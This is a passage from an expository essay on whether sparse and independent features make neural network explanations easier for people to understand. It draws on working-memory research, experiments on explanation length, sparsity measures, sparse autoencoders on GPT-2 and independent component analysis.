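The resource model holds that a person divides a continuous supply of memory among all the items. A fifth item doesn't displace the others, but it makes memory for each one less precise. The low span for shaded cubes fits this view, because complicated objects would need a larger share. That low span is harder to reconcile with a slot that holds any object, however detailed. Other researchers think the limit comes from interference between memories or from the number of relations between items. *Fluid Intelligence Emerges from Representing Relations* lists seven such accounts and finds little consensus among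 researchers.

The dispute affects whether people designing explanations have a particular number of features to aim for. If working memory has a fixed number of slots, going from four features to five might be much worse than going from three to four. If it is a resource divided among items, each additional feature makes the rest slightly harder to remember, and no value of L0 marks the point where understanding fails.

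When people try to keep too much in mind, they may remember the items but forget how they go together. Oberauer (2019), in *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings*, had people remember lists of words and then tested them on one word chosen at random. They made more errors with longer lists, but they mostly confused the right word with another from the same list and very rarely chose a word that hadn't been there. In two statistical models, one with all-or-nothing memories and one with memories of varying strength, the errors came from lost bindings, which are the links between each word and its place. Memory for the words did not suffer. This resembles the binding problem for red circles and blue squares. If explanations work the same way, a reader might remember which eight features were active but forget how they fit together.

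### Variables that have to be considered together

Following an explanation usually requires understanding how its parts are related, but repeating a list does not. Halford, Cowan and Andrews (2007), in *Separating Cognitive Capacity from Knowledge*, proposed that memory and reasoning have related limits but that researchers should measure them differently. They count the items a person can keep active for memory, and the relationships between items for reasoning. *Relational Integration Demands Are Tracked by Temporally Delayed Neural Representations* states that researchers often conflate the two.

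Graeme Halford, Rosemary Baker and colleagues measured the limit on reasoning in *How many variables can humans process?* (2005). They gave people graphs of interactions, which are cases where the effect of one variable depends on another. Suppose that people rate fresh and frozen chocolate cake at 7 and 6, and fresh and frozen carrot cake at 8 and 4. Freshness is worth 1 point for chocolate cake and 4 for carrot cake, so the kind of cake changes the effect of freshness by

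(8 − 4) − (7 − 6) = 3 points.

This is a two-way interaction. Now suppose the figure is 3 for iced cakes and 1 for plain ones. Icing then changes how much the effect of freshness depends on the kind of cake, which is a three-way interaction of 2 points. Each further variable adds another difference between differences and doubles the number of bars on the graph, from 4 to 8, 16 and 32.

The thirty participants were academic staff and graduate students in psychology and computer science, all experienced with such data. They completed a verbal description to match the graph, for instance by choosing whether the difference between fresh and frozen increases or decreases from chocolate to carrot cakes. To keep the amount of reading as constant as possible, Halford's group compared one three-way problem with a pair of two-way problems, so that both conditions had eight bars and a similar amount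 of text. A difference between the conditions would therefore come from having to relate the variables.

In the University of Queensland's *How much information is too much information?* (2005), people were significantly slower and less accurate on four-way interactions than on three-way ones, and they did no better than chance on five-way interactions. Their confidence fell too, and participants commented that "Everything fell apart and I had to go back". *Genetic Basis of a Cognitive Complexity Metric* also puts the limit at four related entities for young adults, compared with three for most five-year-olds and two for most two-year-olds.

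The experiment shows that people with relevant training can fail at problems with five variables even when the data are in front of them. When he announced the result, Halford made the broader claim that humans can conceive of at most four dimensions, but a test of thirty people on one type of problem can't establish that.

Interactions determine whether a reader can take the parts of an explanation one at a time. If eight features each add a fixed amount to a prediction, nine numbers describe the prediction fully (one for each feature and one for the starting value), and the reader can keep a running total. If the effect of every feature may depend on all the others, there are 2⁸ = 256 combinations to describe. In the dense code for coloured shapes, for example, a reader has to consider all four units together.

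People can sometimes get around this limit by combining several variables into one. Body mass index combines height and weight, and a doctor who is used to it can think about how it interacts with age without considering three variables. But the doctor can't tell from the index alone whether a patient is tall or heavy, so combining variables only works if their separate values don't matter.

Overload may also go unnoticed. Halford warned that workers who face too many variables may simplify the task by leaving some out, and so make the wrong decision. A person reading an explanation could do the same by following only the two or three features that make a good story, and might feel that they had understood it.

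### From memory limits to the size of explanations

The argument that explanations should contain only a few features rests on three premises:

1. A person can keep only about four chunks in mind at once.
2. Each active feature takes up one chunk.
3. To understand an explanation, a person has to keep all of it in mind at once.

Few researchers say outright that working-memory limits prevent people from understanding explanations with more than about four active features. Narayanan and colleagues inferred from Miller only that explanations should respect some kind of capacity limit, and they thought experiments would have to determine how sparse explanations need to be.

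The first premise is roughly right for unfamiliar lists that people can't rehearse, though the number varies with the material. The second is often false, because a specialist may treat several features that usually occur together as one chunk. Novices can learn to do this too, but Smith's participants gained less than they should have from ten minutes of practice. Grouping binary digits in threes requires only eight codes, and a large dictionary would contain far more.

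The third premise is the weakest, because memory span and comprehension are different abilities. *The Impact of Symmetry* reports a meta-analysis that estimated the correlation between working memory and reasoning at 0.47 after correcting for measurement error. That would mean they share about 22% of their variance (0.47²), and even the studies with the strongest correlations found no more than half of the variance was shared. These figures describe differences between people, so they don't show how much memory a given explanation requires, but they do make it unsafe to treat a memory test as a test of understanding.

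Someone studying a network can reread an explanation, take notes and come back the next day, whereas Miller's participants heard each list only once. Lipton allowed for this in his more practical version of simulatability. By that standard, a list of forty features that contribute separately would be tedious but perhaps not hard to understand.

Writing things down helps people store information more than it helps them relate it. Halford's participants didn't have to memorize the graphs, and they still failed when five variables interacted. They might have succeeded by calculating each difference and writing it down, but then they would have been following a procedure, which a person with enough time can do for any network. The argument from memory is therefore strongest for parts that a person has to consider together. It supports a limit on how many features interact at least as much as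 a limit on how many are active.

### Testing explanations of different sizes

Doshi-Velez and Kim suggested that the number and form of chunks might affect how well people understand an explanation. Both then worked on experiments to test this. Narayanan and colleagues ran the first set, and *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) extended it.

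The explanations were decision sets, or lists of if-then rules, which the researchers wrote by hand to resemble an algorithm's output. The rules were all about aliens, so that participants couldn't rely on what they already knew. Half the experiments covered the aliens' tastes in food and half their medicines, but both used the same logical structure.

In one example, a rule defines "windy" as "checking the news or coughing", and another implies that the alien wants fruit and grains on windy weekends. The participant learns that it is the weekend and the alien is coughing, sees some recommended ingredients, and consults a dictionary that lists bagels, rice and pasta as grains. The participant then has to decide whether the recommendation agrees with the rules, while the whole explanation stays on the screen.

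Narayanan and colleagues varied three things in separate experiments:

- length, with 2, 6 or 10 lines and either 2 or 5 terms in the part of a rule that gives the output
- new concepts, with between one and five, which either had a name and a line of their own, like "windy", or appeared in full wherever a rule needed them
- repetition, with each input condition appearing between one and five times

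They recruited 600 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and analysed responses from the 452 who passed practice questions and didn't spend far too long on an answer. Lage and colleagues, who recruited 900 people and kept 367, used similar variations and added two tasks. In forward simulation, participants predicted a suitable recommendation. In the counterfactual task, they decided whether changing one observation would change the alien's satisfaction.

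The table shows the estimated effect of each change on response time, using only correct answers. Each range covers the food and medicine versions.

| Change | Effect in 2018 (seconds) | Effect in 2019 (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | +3.3 to +3.8 | +1.0 to +1.2 |
| One more output term | +1.3 to +1.7 | +1.6 to +2.4 |
| One more new concept | +4.6 to +8.4 | +5.9 to +6.0 |
| Concepts spelled out, not named | −11.8 to −15.3 | −7.9 to −13.0 |
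| One more repetition | +2.1 to +2.4 | +0.9 to +1.9 |

Some of these effects may be due to chance. New concepts had a statistically significant effect in all four versions, and so did spelling them out. Extra lines had a significant effect in both 2018 versions but in only one 2019 version. The 2019 paper identifies that version as food in its text but as medicine in its table, so one of them probably has the labels reversed. Repetition had a significant effect only in the 2018 food version.

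The papers also differed in how much time extra lines added. Going from 2 lines to 10 added 26 to 30 seconds in the 2018 paper but only 8 to 9 seconds in the 2019 paper, even though several of the same researchers used very similar materials. These results therefore don't establish a general figure for the time each extra line adds.

New concepts consistently slowed participants more than extra lines did. One likely reason is that participants needed every new concept to reach the answer, whereas they could skip a line once they saw that it didn't apply. This fits the idea that parts a person must use together are more demanding than parts of a long list, but it isn't a direct test, because participants could work out the concepts one after another.

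The researchers had expected that naming a concept would save time, but participants were faster when the rules spelled it out, partly because each named concept adds a line. In the 2018 experiment, there were three extra lines on average, which at 3.3 to 3.8 seconds each would account for most of the difference. Narayanan and colleagues thought the effect was larger than extra lines alone would produce. Miller's account of recoding suggests another reason. Participants had just met the word "windy" and had to look up its meaning, so it was not yet a chunk in his sense. A name saves effort only after a person has learned it, and these participants saw a different alien with different rules in every question. The labels on a network's features might likewise slow readers down at first and help them later, but neither experiment lasted long enough to show this.

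### Accuracy, satisfaction and noticing mistakes

Accuracy changed much less than response time. In the 2018 medicine experiments, it fell slightly as explanations became longer (p = 0.0001) and rose slightly with more new concepts (p = 0.0004). Narayanan and colleagues suggested that some kinds of complexity may make people think more slowly and carefully. In the 2019 experiments, no change to the explanation significantly affected accuracy. The kind of question mattered more, as people were less accurate at judging the effect of a changed observation than at predicting a recommendation.

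These results count against a sharp cut-off at four or seven items, at least when the explanation stays visible. They are weaker evidence that length does no harm to understanding. The researchers told participants to put accuracy before speed, which encourages people to spend longer on hard questions rather than get them wrong. They also excluded people who failed the practice questions. In 2019 this exclusion and the time limit removed 59% of those recruited, and the people who remained were probably better than average at following rules.

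People were mostly less satisfied with explanations that took longer to use. In the 2018 study, each extra line lowered the rating by 0.17 to 0.19 points on a ten-point scale, so a ten-line explanation scored about one and a half points below a two-line one. New concepts lowered ratings in the food version but had no detectable effect in the medicine version. In the 2019 study, people rated explanations as harder to use when they contained more lines, more output terms or more concepts. Lage and colleagues point out that Mechanical Turk workers earn more per hour when they finish quickly, so participants may have disliked long explanations because they reduced their hourly pay.

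Neither set of experiments measured whether explanations help people notice a model's mistakes, since participants only had to check answers against the rules. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) used a more realistic task, predicting house prices, and compared models with two and eight features. Participants simulated a model more accurately when they could see how it worked and it used only two features, so the number of features can affect accuracy as well as time. But seeing how the model worked made people less able to notice and correct its large errors, apparently because it gave them too much to attend to. That effect came from showing the model's workings, so it doesn't establish that using fewer features helps people catch errors.

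Some evidence favours longer explanations. Fürnkranz and colleagues asked people which rules were more plausible and found no general preference for shorter ones. Lage and colleagues cite earlier work in which people sometimes found larger models more interpretable, and a study of recommendation systems by Kulesza and colleagues (2013) in which participants needed complete explanations to understand accurately how the system worked. A short explanation may be quick to use because it leaves out something the reader needs.

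These findings differ partly because the researchers asked different questions. A person can find a ten-line rule slow to apply and still think it more believable than a two-line one, because it mentions more of the considerations that seem relevant. However, Bussone and colleagues (2015), also cited by Lage and colleagues, found that very detailed explanations from clinical decision systems increased users' trust but led them to rely on the systems too much. Short explanations, or none, prevented the over-reliance but reduced trust.

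## What sparsity is and why it should help people understand

In the experiments with aliens, researchers wrote the rules that participants read. A neural network doesn't come with such rules, only a vector of activations. Anyone who wants a short explanation first has to re-describe that vector using a sparse code, in which only a few features are active.

Suppose a dictionary contains N features. The code for an input is the list of their activations, z = (z₁, …, z_N). The code is K-sparse if at most K of these activations are nonzero, and simply "sparse" if K is much smaller than N. *Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) gives an example from the language model GPT-2, which represents each token (a word or part of a word) with 768 numbers at every layer. A public dictionary for layer 8 has about 25,000 features, of which an average of 65, or 0.26%, are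 active for each token.

### What has to be sparse

Sparsity can mean that few features are active for each input, or that each feature is active for few inputs. In a table of activations with a row for each feature and a column for each input, the first kind makes the columns mostly zeros and the second makes the rows mostly zeros. Bricken (2025), in *Sparse Representations in Artificial and Biological Neural Networks*, uses the word in the first sense, to mean that only a small fraction of neurons are active at any time.

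These two properties have the same average because they count the same nonzero entries. If 0.26% of the features are active for an average token, then an average feature is active for 0.26% of tokens. But individual tokens and features can be very different from the average. One feature might be active for every token, even though no token has more than 65 active features. Or thousands of features might each be active for only one token in a million, but all for the same token, whose representation would then be very hard to read.

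Sparse columns help a reader understand a single input, while sparse rows help with working out what a feature means, since a feature that is active for most inputs is hard to characterize from examples.

A sparse code can have a large dictionary, and usually does. The GPT-2 dictionary has 32 times as many features as the layer has activations (*GPT2 Small SAEs*). A person reading a single token looks at 65 numbers instead of 768, but would have to learn about 25,000 labels to know the whole dictionary.

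In *Non-negative matrix factorization with sparseness constraints*, Hoyer (2004) concluded that what should be sparse depends on the application. His method rebuilds each data item as a sum of building blocks, none of which can have a negative weight. A doctor who uses it to find diseases in a table of patients' symptoms might assume that each disease is rare but causes many symptoms. For pictures, one might assume that each building block is rare and affects only a small part of the image.

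Hoyer's results for photographs of faces depended on this choice. When he required each building block to cover few pixels, he got local parts of faces. When he instead required each block to be active in few photographs, he got patterns that covered the whole face, because each block then had to account for more of the picture. A sparse code for faces therefore need not consist of noses and mouths. (Networks with sparse weights, in which each unit has few connections, are a separate subject.)

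### Measuring sparsity

L0 counts the activations that aren't zero. L1 adds up their sizes:

L1 = |z₁| + |z₂| + … + |z_N|

Hoyer's index compares L1 with the ordinary length of the vector, L2 = √(z₁² + … + z_N²):

Hoyer's index = (√N − L1/L2) / (√N − 1)

Hoyer's index is 1 if only one activation is nonzero and 0 if all the activations have the same size. For the code (3, 0, 4, 0), L0 is 2, L1 is 7 and L2 is √(9 + 16) = 5. The code has four activations and √4 = 2, so the index is (2 − 7/5) / (2 − 1) = 0.6.

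| Code | L0 | L1 | Hoyer's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 5, 0) | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| (3, 0, 4, 0) | 2 | 7 | 0.6 |
| (3, 0.1, 4, 0.1) | 4 | 7.2 | 0.56 |
| (2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5) | 4 | 10 | 0 |
| (6, 0, 8, 0) | 2 | 14 | 0.6 |

The third code differs from the second only by two tiny activations, yet its L0 is twice as high. For this reason, Hurley and Rickard (2008), in *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, consider L0 completely inappropriate for noisy data. Researchers can ignore activations below a threshold, but L0 then depends on the threshold they choose. In *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, one of the methods that O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) used on GPT-2 never produced an activation of exactly zero, so all 16,896 activations counted toward L0. After they discarded values below 0.00001, L0 was about 18.6.

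L0 is also hard to minimize. A small change to a nonzero activation leaves L0 the same, so a training algorithm can't tell which direction would reduce it. L1 falls steadily as activations shrink, and Hurley and Rickard note that in most settings, minimizing L1 gives a code with the same active features as minimizing L0. Most methods therefore minimize L1 and report L0.

A drawback of L1 is that it depends on scale. The last code in the table is the second one doubled, so it is equally sparse but its L1 is twice as high. An algorithm could therefore lower L1 without switching anything off, by making all the activations smaller and the dictionary's directions longer. O'Neill and colleagues prevent this by fixing the length of every direction at 1.

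Hoyer's index doesn't have this problem, but it changes when a code is duplicated. It is 1 for (1, 0) but 0.59 for (1, 0, 1, 0). Hurley and Rickard compared fifteen measures against six criteria, one of which is that duplicating a code should leave its sparsity unchanged. Four of the criteria come from research on inequality of wealth. Only the Gini index, which economists use to measure inequality, met all six.

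L0 with a sensible threshold is a better guide than the Gini index to how easy a code is to read, because the absolute number of active features matters to a human reader. Duplicating a code doesn't change its Gini index, so a code with 20 active features out of 1,000 is as sparse by that measure as one with 2 out of 100, even though the reader has ten times as many features to consider. Ayonrinde and colleagues explain that researchers use L0 as a proxy for interpretability partly because human ratings are slow to collect and partly because a training algorithm can't calculate how to improve them.

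### Sparse coding

Sparse autoencoders draw on sparse coding, a method that came from research on vision. In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, Olshausen and Field (1996) wanted to explain why cells in the visual cortex respond to edges at a particular place and angle. They conjectured that any natural image consists of a few elements from a large set, and designed an algorithm to find those elements.

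Let x be an image, D a dictionary whose columns are the features, and z the code. The algorithm minimizes

‖x − Dz‖² + λ · [S(z₁) + … + S(z_N)].

The first term is the reconstruction error, which is the squared difference between the image and the weighted sum of features. The second term penalizes spreading activity over many features, and λ sets the trade-off between reconstruction error and sparsity. Olshausen and Field tried three versions of S and got similar results with all of them. One version was the absolute value |z|, which makes the penalty L1.

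Neither the dictionary nor the codes are known at the start, so the algorithm alternates between them:

1. Inference: keep the dictionary fixed and find the code that minimizes the total for each image.
2. Dictionary learning: keep the codes fixed and adjust the features slightly to reduce the average reconstruction error.

As an example of inference, suppose the three features that share two units have directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), and the units' activations are (0.5, 0.87). The code (1, 1, 0) reproduces these activations exactly, but so do (2, 2, 1) and (3, 3, 2), because the three directions add up to zero. The codes have L1 values of 2, 5 and 8, so (1, 1, 0) has the smallest penalty. This requires that the code's values can't be negative, because (0, 0, −1) would also fit and is sparser.

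The penalty also makes the activations too small. With λ = 0.1, the best code in this example is (0.9, 0.9, 0) rather than (1, 1, 0), because the smaller activations reduce the penalty by more than they increase the reconstruction error. Researchers call this shrinkage, and several newer sparse autoencoder designs try to correct it.

Olshausen and Field trained 192 features on 16-by-16-pixel patches from ten photographs of landscapes in the American northwest. After about 400,000 image presentations, most of the features were short edges or stripes, each with its own position, angle and width, much like the patterns that activate cells in the visual cortex. Principal components analysis, an older method that finds the perpendicular directions along which the data vary most, produced patterns that extended over the whole patch.

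Olshausen and Field also made artificial images by adding together a few known elements, and their algorithm recovered those elements even when the elements weren't at right angles to each other. This is good evidence that sparse coding finds the true features when the data are sparse. The landscape results are less direct evidence because nobody knows a landscape's true features. They were looking for an efficient code that resembled the brain's and didn't test whether people could understand it.

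### Replacing inference with one learned step

Inference is slow because it requires many small steps for every input. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) replaces it with a single calculation. If y is the vector of activations from the network under study, the SAE computes

z = ReLU(Wy + b)

ŷ = Dz + c.

The first line is the encoder, which multiplies the activations by a weight matrix, adds a constant to each result and replaces negative numbers with zero. The second line is the decoder, which rebuilds the activations from the dictionary. Training adjusts W, b, D and c together to reduce the same kind of total as in sparse coding, usually with an L1 penalty. After training, the encoder can produce a code for a new input immediately.

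Statisticians call this amortized inference, because the work of training is spread over all later uses. The difference between the encoder's code and the best possible sparse code is the amortization gap. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) notes that the gap disappears only if the encoder is flexible enough and well enough trained.

O'Neill and colleagues proved that if features outnumber units and two or more can be active at once, an ordinary SAE encoder can't recover every code correctly, whatever its weights, even when slower methods could.

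The example of three features in two units shows why. When feature 1 is active together with feature 2 or feature 3, the encoder's output for feature 1 must not change with the other feature's strength. The weights for feature 1 must therefore be at right angles to the directions of both other features. In a plane, only a vector of zeros is at right angles to both, and an encoder with zero weights can't detect feature 1.

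The theorem doesn't give the size of the gap, so O'Neill and colleagues measured it on artificial data with 8 units and 16 features, 3 of them active at a time. They matched the learned features with the true ones and calculated the average correlation between their activations. When each method had to learn both the dictionary and the codes, sparse coding scored over 10% higher than the SAE. An encoder with an extra layer was only slightly better than the SAE at predicting the codes, though it learned a dictionary about 10% closer to the true one. These data were simpler than real activations because the features were uncorrelated and the same number was always active.

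### Why sparse features might be the right ones

A method can make a code sparse without making it meaningful, but Klindt and colleagues argue in two steps that sparse features should correspond to real factors. First, trained networks represent the factors behind their data linearly. Second, if those factors are sparse, sparse coding can separate them.

The first step relies on a theorem that Reizinger and colleagues proved in *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (2024). Suppose that factors z produce an input x = g(z), such as an image, and that a network turns the image into activations y = f(x). Both g and f can be complicated, but the theorem shows that, under certain conditions, the combined mapping from factors to activations is linear:

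y = Az, where A is a fixed matrix.

The network must be a classifier trained to the lowest possible cross-entropy, a loss that is higher when the network assigns a lower probability to the correct class. The data must also come from factors that cluster by class on the surface of a sphere.

A linear mapping A preserves the factors but can mix them, for example when two features lie at 45 degrees to the units' axes. Someone who knows A can undo the mixture, but the theorem doesn't provide A.

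Klindt and colleagues also tested linearity by subtraction. They took an image network's vector for a pink ball, subtracted the vector for a ball and added the vector for an elephant. The result was close to the vector for a pink elephant, so "pink" had approximately the same direction for both objects. This is only one example, and researchers had to choose the pictures by hand.

Sparsity can help find such directions without hand-picked examples. Suppose two factors have the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1). If only one factor is usually present, most activations lie on two diagonal lines. A dictionary containing the diagonals can represent each of these inputs with one active feature, while the original units need two, so minimizing the number of active features leads to the diagonals. But if both factors are always present in varying amounts, the activations fill the plane. Nearly every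 input then needs two features whichever pair of directions we choose, so sparsity gives no reason to prefer the true pair.

When there are more factors than units, we also need to know whether the activations contain enough information to recover the factors. Compressed sensing, the theory of reconstructing sparse signals from few measurements, gives a condition for this. With M units and N factors, of which at most K are active, recovery is possible with high probability if

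M > C · K · log(N/K),

where C is a constant. The right-hand side grows roughly with the amount of information needed to specify which K of the N factors are active. It depends only weakly on N, which is why a network could store far more features than it has units.

For the GPT-2 dictionary, K = 65, N = 25,000 and M = 768. Using the natural logarithm,

65 × log(25,000/65) ≈ 65 × 5.95 ≈ 387.

Since 768 is greater than 387, the condition holds comfortably if the constant C is 1, and GPT-2 can have up to 150 active features per token. If C is 2, the limit is 64, just below the actual average. This calculation omits C, as Klindt and colleagues do when they plot the limits for various models, so it shows that recovery is plausible but doesn't prove that it is possible.

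Caution is also needed because K should be a maximum, but 65 is an average that many tokens exceed. Both 65 and 25,000 describe the SAE's output, so using them here assumes that the SAE has found roughly the right number of features. The theory also requires the directions to be spread out enough to keep different sparse codes distinct. It assumes that we know these directions, but an SAE has to learn them from the data.

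Klindt and colleagues acknowledge that their two steps rest on different assumptions. The theorem about classifiers often assumes dense factors and as many units as factors. Compressed sensing needs sparse factors and is only useful when there are fewer units than factors. Neither result alone covers a network that stores thousands of sparse factors in superposition. They also report that SAEs trained on different models don't always find the same features, and suggest that poor inference may be part of the reason.

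### The argument from sparsity

Hoyer wrote that using few active components makes a code "easy to interpret", and many later researchers have treated sparsity as a stand-in for interpretability. Spelled out, the reasoning is:

1. People can consider only a few items at once.
2. A sparse code describes each input with a few active features.
3. Each of these features means something to the reader.
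4. Therefore, people can understand a sparse code.

The evidence on memory and reasoning supports the first premise mainly for items that a person must relate to each other, so the number of active features matters less if they don't interact.

The second premise uses "few" in a different sense from the first. Sixty-five is a small fraction of 25,000, which is what matters for compressed sensing, but it is nine times Miller's seven and sixteen times the more recent estimate of four. It also covers only a single token at one of GPT-2's twelve layers. For a passage of 128 tokens, the length used to train the dictionary, a person would have about 8,300 feature activations to read at that layer.

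One could increase the penalty until only four or five features remain active, but this makes the reconstruction worse. Even with 65 active features, the GPT-2 dictionary misses 7% of the variation in the activations. Ayonrinde and colleagues point out that keeping the same accuracy with fewer active features typically requires a larger dictionary, which may split existing features into narrower ones.

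A better reply is to rank the features and show only the strongest. How well this works depends on how unequal the activations are. If all 65 activations are the same size, the top five make up 8% of the total. If each activation is 20% smaller than the one before, the top five make up 67%. L0 is 65 in both cases, but Hoyer's index, calculated over the active features, is 0 in the first and 0.72 in the second. Researchers who plan to show only the strongest features should therefore report a measure of concentration as well as L0.

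Ranking features by strength can still leave out something important. Suppose a model reads "the film was not good", and features for films and praise are strongly active while a feature for negation is weakly active. A reader who sees only the top two features would get the meaning backwards. Ranking features by their effect on the model's output would avoid this if negation strongly affects what the model predicts next. But the ranking would then depend on which output someone wants to explain, which is acceptable for explaining one decision but less helpful for understanding the representation in general.

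The third premise depends on the factors being sparse. Ayonrinde and colleagues offer this only as a hypothesis to explain why SAEs compress activations so well. The hypothesis seems reasonable for objects, since most photographs don't contain an elephant. But every photograph has a brightness, every visible object has an orientation and every word has a position in its sentence. If a network uses such properties, the natural features for representing them would be dense.

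A sparsity penalty applies every time a feature is active, so a feature that is useful for every input, such as image brightness, incurs it most often. The method might leave brightness out, or replace it with separate features for dark, medium and bright images. A reader might find "bright" easier to understand than a position on a scale, but would have a less accurate idea of what the network computes. Exempting a few features from the penalty could avoid this. These features would appear in every explanation, but a reader would only have to learn them once.

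Even if the factors are sparse, an SAE's encoder recovers them imperfectly. Researchers can keep the SAE's dictionary and find the codes with slower, step-by-step inference, or they can train a more flexible encoder. O'Neill and colleagues tested alternatives to the standard encoder on GPT-2, training each with its own dictionary. They had GPT-4o explain each of 500 features from each method, and a second copy of GPT-4o used each explanation to predict which new examples would activate the feature. The median score, out of a perfect 1, was 0.83 for an encoder with one extra layer and around 0.6 for both the standard SAE and a step-by-step method.

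The step-by-step method's code had about half as many active features as the SAE's (an L0 of 18.6 compared with 35.7), yet its features were no easier to explain. This is weak evidence against using L0 as a proxy for interpretability, because O'Neill and colleagues hadn't tuned the step-by-step method well and no people took part.

Earlier researchers chose simple encoders because they worried that a more powerful one would find features the network itself doesn't use. O'Neill and colleagues think this is too restrictive, because a language model's own representations result from many rounds of computation. Their test can't settle the disagreement, because it measures only whether an explanation predicts when a feature is active, and a feature could be very predictable even if the network doesn't use it.

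Finally, the conclusion doesn't follow even if all three premises are true. Sparsity limits how many features a reader has to combine, but the reader may know what each one means and still not know what they mean together. In the film example, showing "negation" beside "praise" helps only if the reader can tell that the negation reverses the praise rather than applying to another part of the sentence.

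## What independence is and why it should help people understand

A person could read "praise" and "negation" one at a time if neither feature changed what the other meant. Researchers often ask for independent features with this in mind, but "independent" can mean at least four things:

- Statistical independence means that knowing the value of one factor tells nothing about the value of another, so P(a and b) = P(a) · P(b) for every pair of values.
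- Separate control means that changing one feature changes only one factor.
- Free recombination means that every value of one factor can occur with every value of the others.
- Independent additivity means that the explanation of several features together is the sum of their separate explanations.

Statistical independence guarantees free recombination, because the product of two positive probabilities can't be zero. Otherwise the four properties can easily come apart.

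| Features | Statistical independence | Separate control | Free recombination | Additive explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The four units of the dense code for coloured shapes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Colour and shape, when most squares are green | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Praise and negation, when negation is equally common with and without praise | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Animal and bird | No | One way only | No | Yes |

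If all sixteen objects are equally likely, the four units of the dense code are statistically independent, because every setting of them occurs equally often. But no unit has a meaning of its own, and switching one can turn a green square into a red circle. In the readable colour-plus-shape code, the units are statistically dependent, because no object turns on both the green unit and the red one. Looking for statistically independent units would therefore mean choosing the dense code over the readable one.

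The features "animal" and "bird" are strongly dependent, because every bird is an animal. An artist can turn a bird into some other animal but can't draw a bird that isn't an animal. People can still understand the two features together by combining their separate explanations, since "an animal, and specifically a bird" means what its parts suggest.

### The number of combinations

Twenty factors that are each present or absent can combine in 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 ways. If the explanation of a combination is the sum of its factors' explanations, a person who has learned those 20 explanations can work out what any combination means. Olah considers this critical for understanding neural networks, because the amount to learn then grows in proportion to the number of features instead of doubling with each new one.

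If the factors are entangled, a person also has to learn how they act together. Twenty factors form 190 pairs, 1,140 groups of three and 4,845 groups of four. The roughly 25,000 features in the GPT-2 dictionary form about 312 million pairs. Ayonrinde and colleagues, who defined independent additivity, argue that people can't hold so many sets of features in working memory, so understanding one concept must not depend on arbitrary interactions with others.

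The number of pairs is better evidence about how much a person would have to learn, or how long researchers would have to study a network. Working memory is the wrong limit to cite here, because nobody needs to think about all the pairs at once. Factors can also fall between full additivity and full entanglement. If twenty factors interacted only in pairs, there would be 210 things to learn (20 factors and 190 pairs), which a specialist might manage.

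The argument requires additive explanations, which are easy to confuse with a weaker property. Ayonrinde and colleagues note that the meaning of "sum" depends on the kind of explanation. Summing words can mean stringing adjectives together, as in "a big, blue, bouncy ball", while summing activations means adding vectors. Any SAE with a linear decoder is additive in the vector sense, because each active feature contributes its own vector to the reconstruction.

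But the network's original units satisfy the vector version too, since a list of activations is the sum of what each unit contributes. Ayonrinde and colleagues accept this when they compare the sizes of different codes, although they also describe the same activations as too entangled to interpret. Adding vectors therefore can't be enough, because the meanings have to add as well. A linear decoder doesn't ensure this. For example, the meanings of "toy" and "gun" don't combine as simply as those of "blue" and "ball".

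Ayonrinde and colleagues also expect additivity to let researchers change one feature and understand the effect without considering the others. This holds for the effect on the reconstructed vector, but the network's later layers are non-linear, so the effect on its output may still depend on which other features are active.

### Factorial codes and independent component analysis

Methods for finding independent features mostly look for statistical independence, which is easier to calculate than additivity of meaning. In the late 1980s, the neuroscientist Horace Barlow proposed that the brain might use factorial codes, in which the probability of any pattern is the product of the probabilities of its parts. With twenty on-off units, twenty probabilities are enough to calculate the probability of each of the 1,048,576 patterns. An animal with such a code could notice when two things occurred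 together more often than expected by chance.

The dense code for coloured shapes is hard to read even though it is factorial. The same data can also have several factorial codes. For example, if a and b are independent tosses of a fair coin, then a is also independent of whether a and b match, so the two tosses can be coded as a and b, or as a and whether they match.

Independent component analysis (ICA) narrows the choice by assuming that the factors mix linearly:

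x = As

Here x is the observed data, s lists the unknown factors (or sources), and A is an unknown matrix of weights. In the standard example, several people talk at once in a room, and each microphone records a different weighted sum of their voices.

*Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (2026) explains what the observations can't determine. Doubling a source and halving its weights leaves x unchanged, and so does listing the sources in another order. These ambiguities matter little to a reader, but Gaussian sources, whose values follow the bell curve, cause a more serious problem. Two independent Gaussian sources with the same variance form a round cloud of points that looks the same after any rotation, so the data can't identify the original axes. The theorem behind ICA, as *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) presents it, therefore allows at most one Gaussian source.

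ICA algorithms typically take three steps:

1. Subtract the average from each variable.
2. Transform the data so that the variables are uncorrelated and have equal variance. If there are as many sources as variables, only a rotation is then left to find.
3. Search for the directions along which the data look least Gaussian.

The last step works because a sum of independent variables tends to be closer to Gaussian than the variables themselves. We can see this by comparing average fourth powers. A Gaussian variable with mean 0 and variance 1 has an average fourth power of 3. The table uses two kinds of source with the same mean and variance. The coin is −1 or 1 with equal probability. The sparse source is zero 90% of the time and otherwise about −3.16 or 3.16.

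| | Coin | Sparse source |
|---|---|---|
| One source | 1 | 10 |
| Equal mixture of two sources | 2 | 6.5 |
| Gaussian | 3 | 3 |

In both columns, mixing moves the value towards 3, so the directions furthest from 3 are the unmixed sources.

ICA and sparse coding look for much the same thing when the factors are sparse. The penalty in sparse coding has a separate term for each activation, which amounts to assuming that the features are statistically independent and usually close to zero. Ordinary ICA, however, returns no more components than there are units, so it can't separate features stored in superposition. It can also recover sources that aren't sparse, like the coins.

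### Testing independent components of words

Musil and Mareček (2022), in *Exploring Interpretability of Independent Components of Word Embeddings*, tested whether ICA makes word vectors easier to understand. They trained word2vec, which learns a vector for each word from the words that appear near it, on a large collection of news and parliamentary text. They then used ICA to convert each 512-number vector into 512 components.

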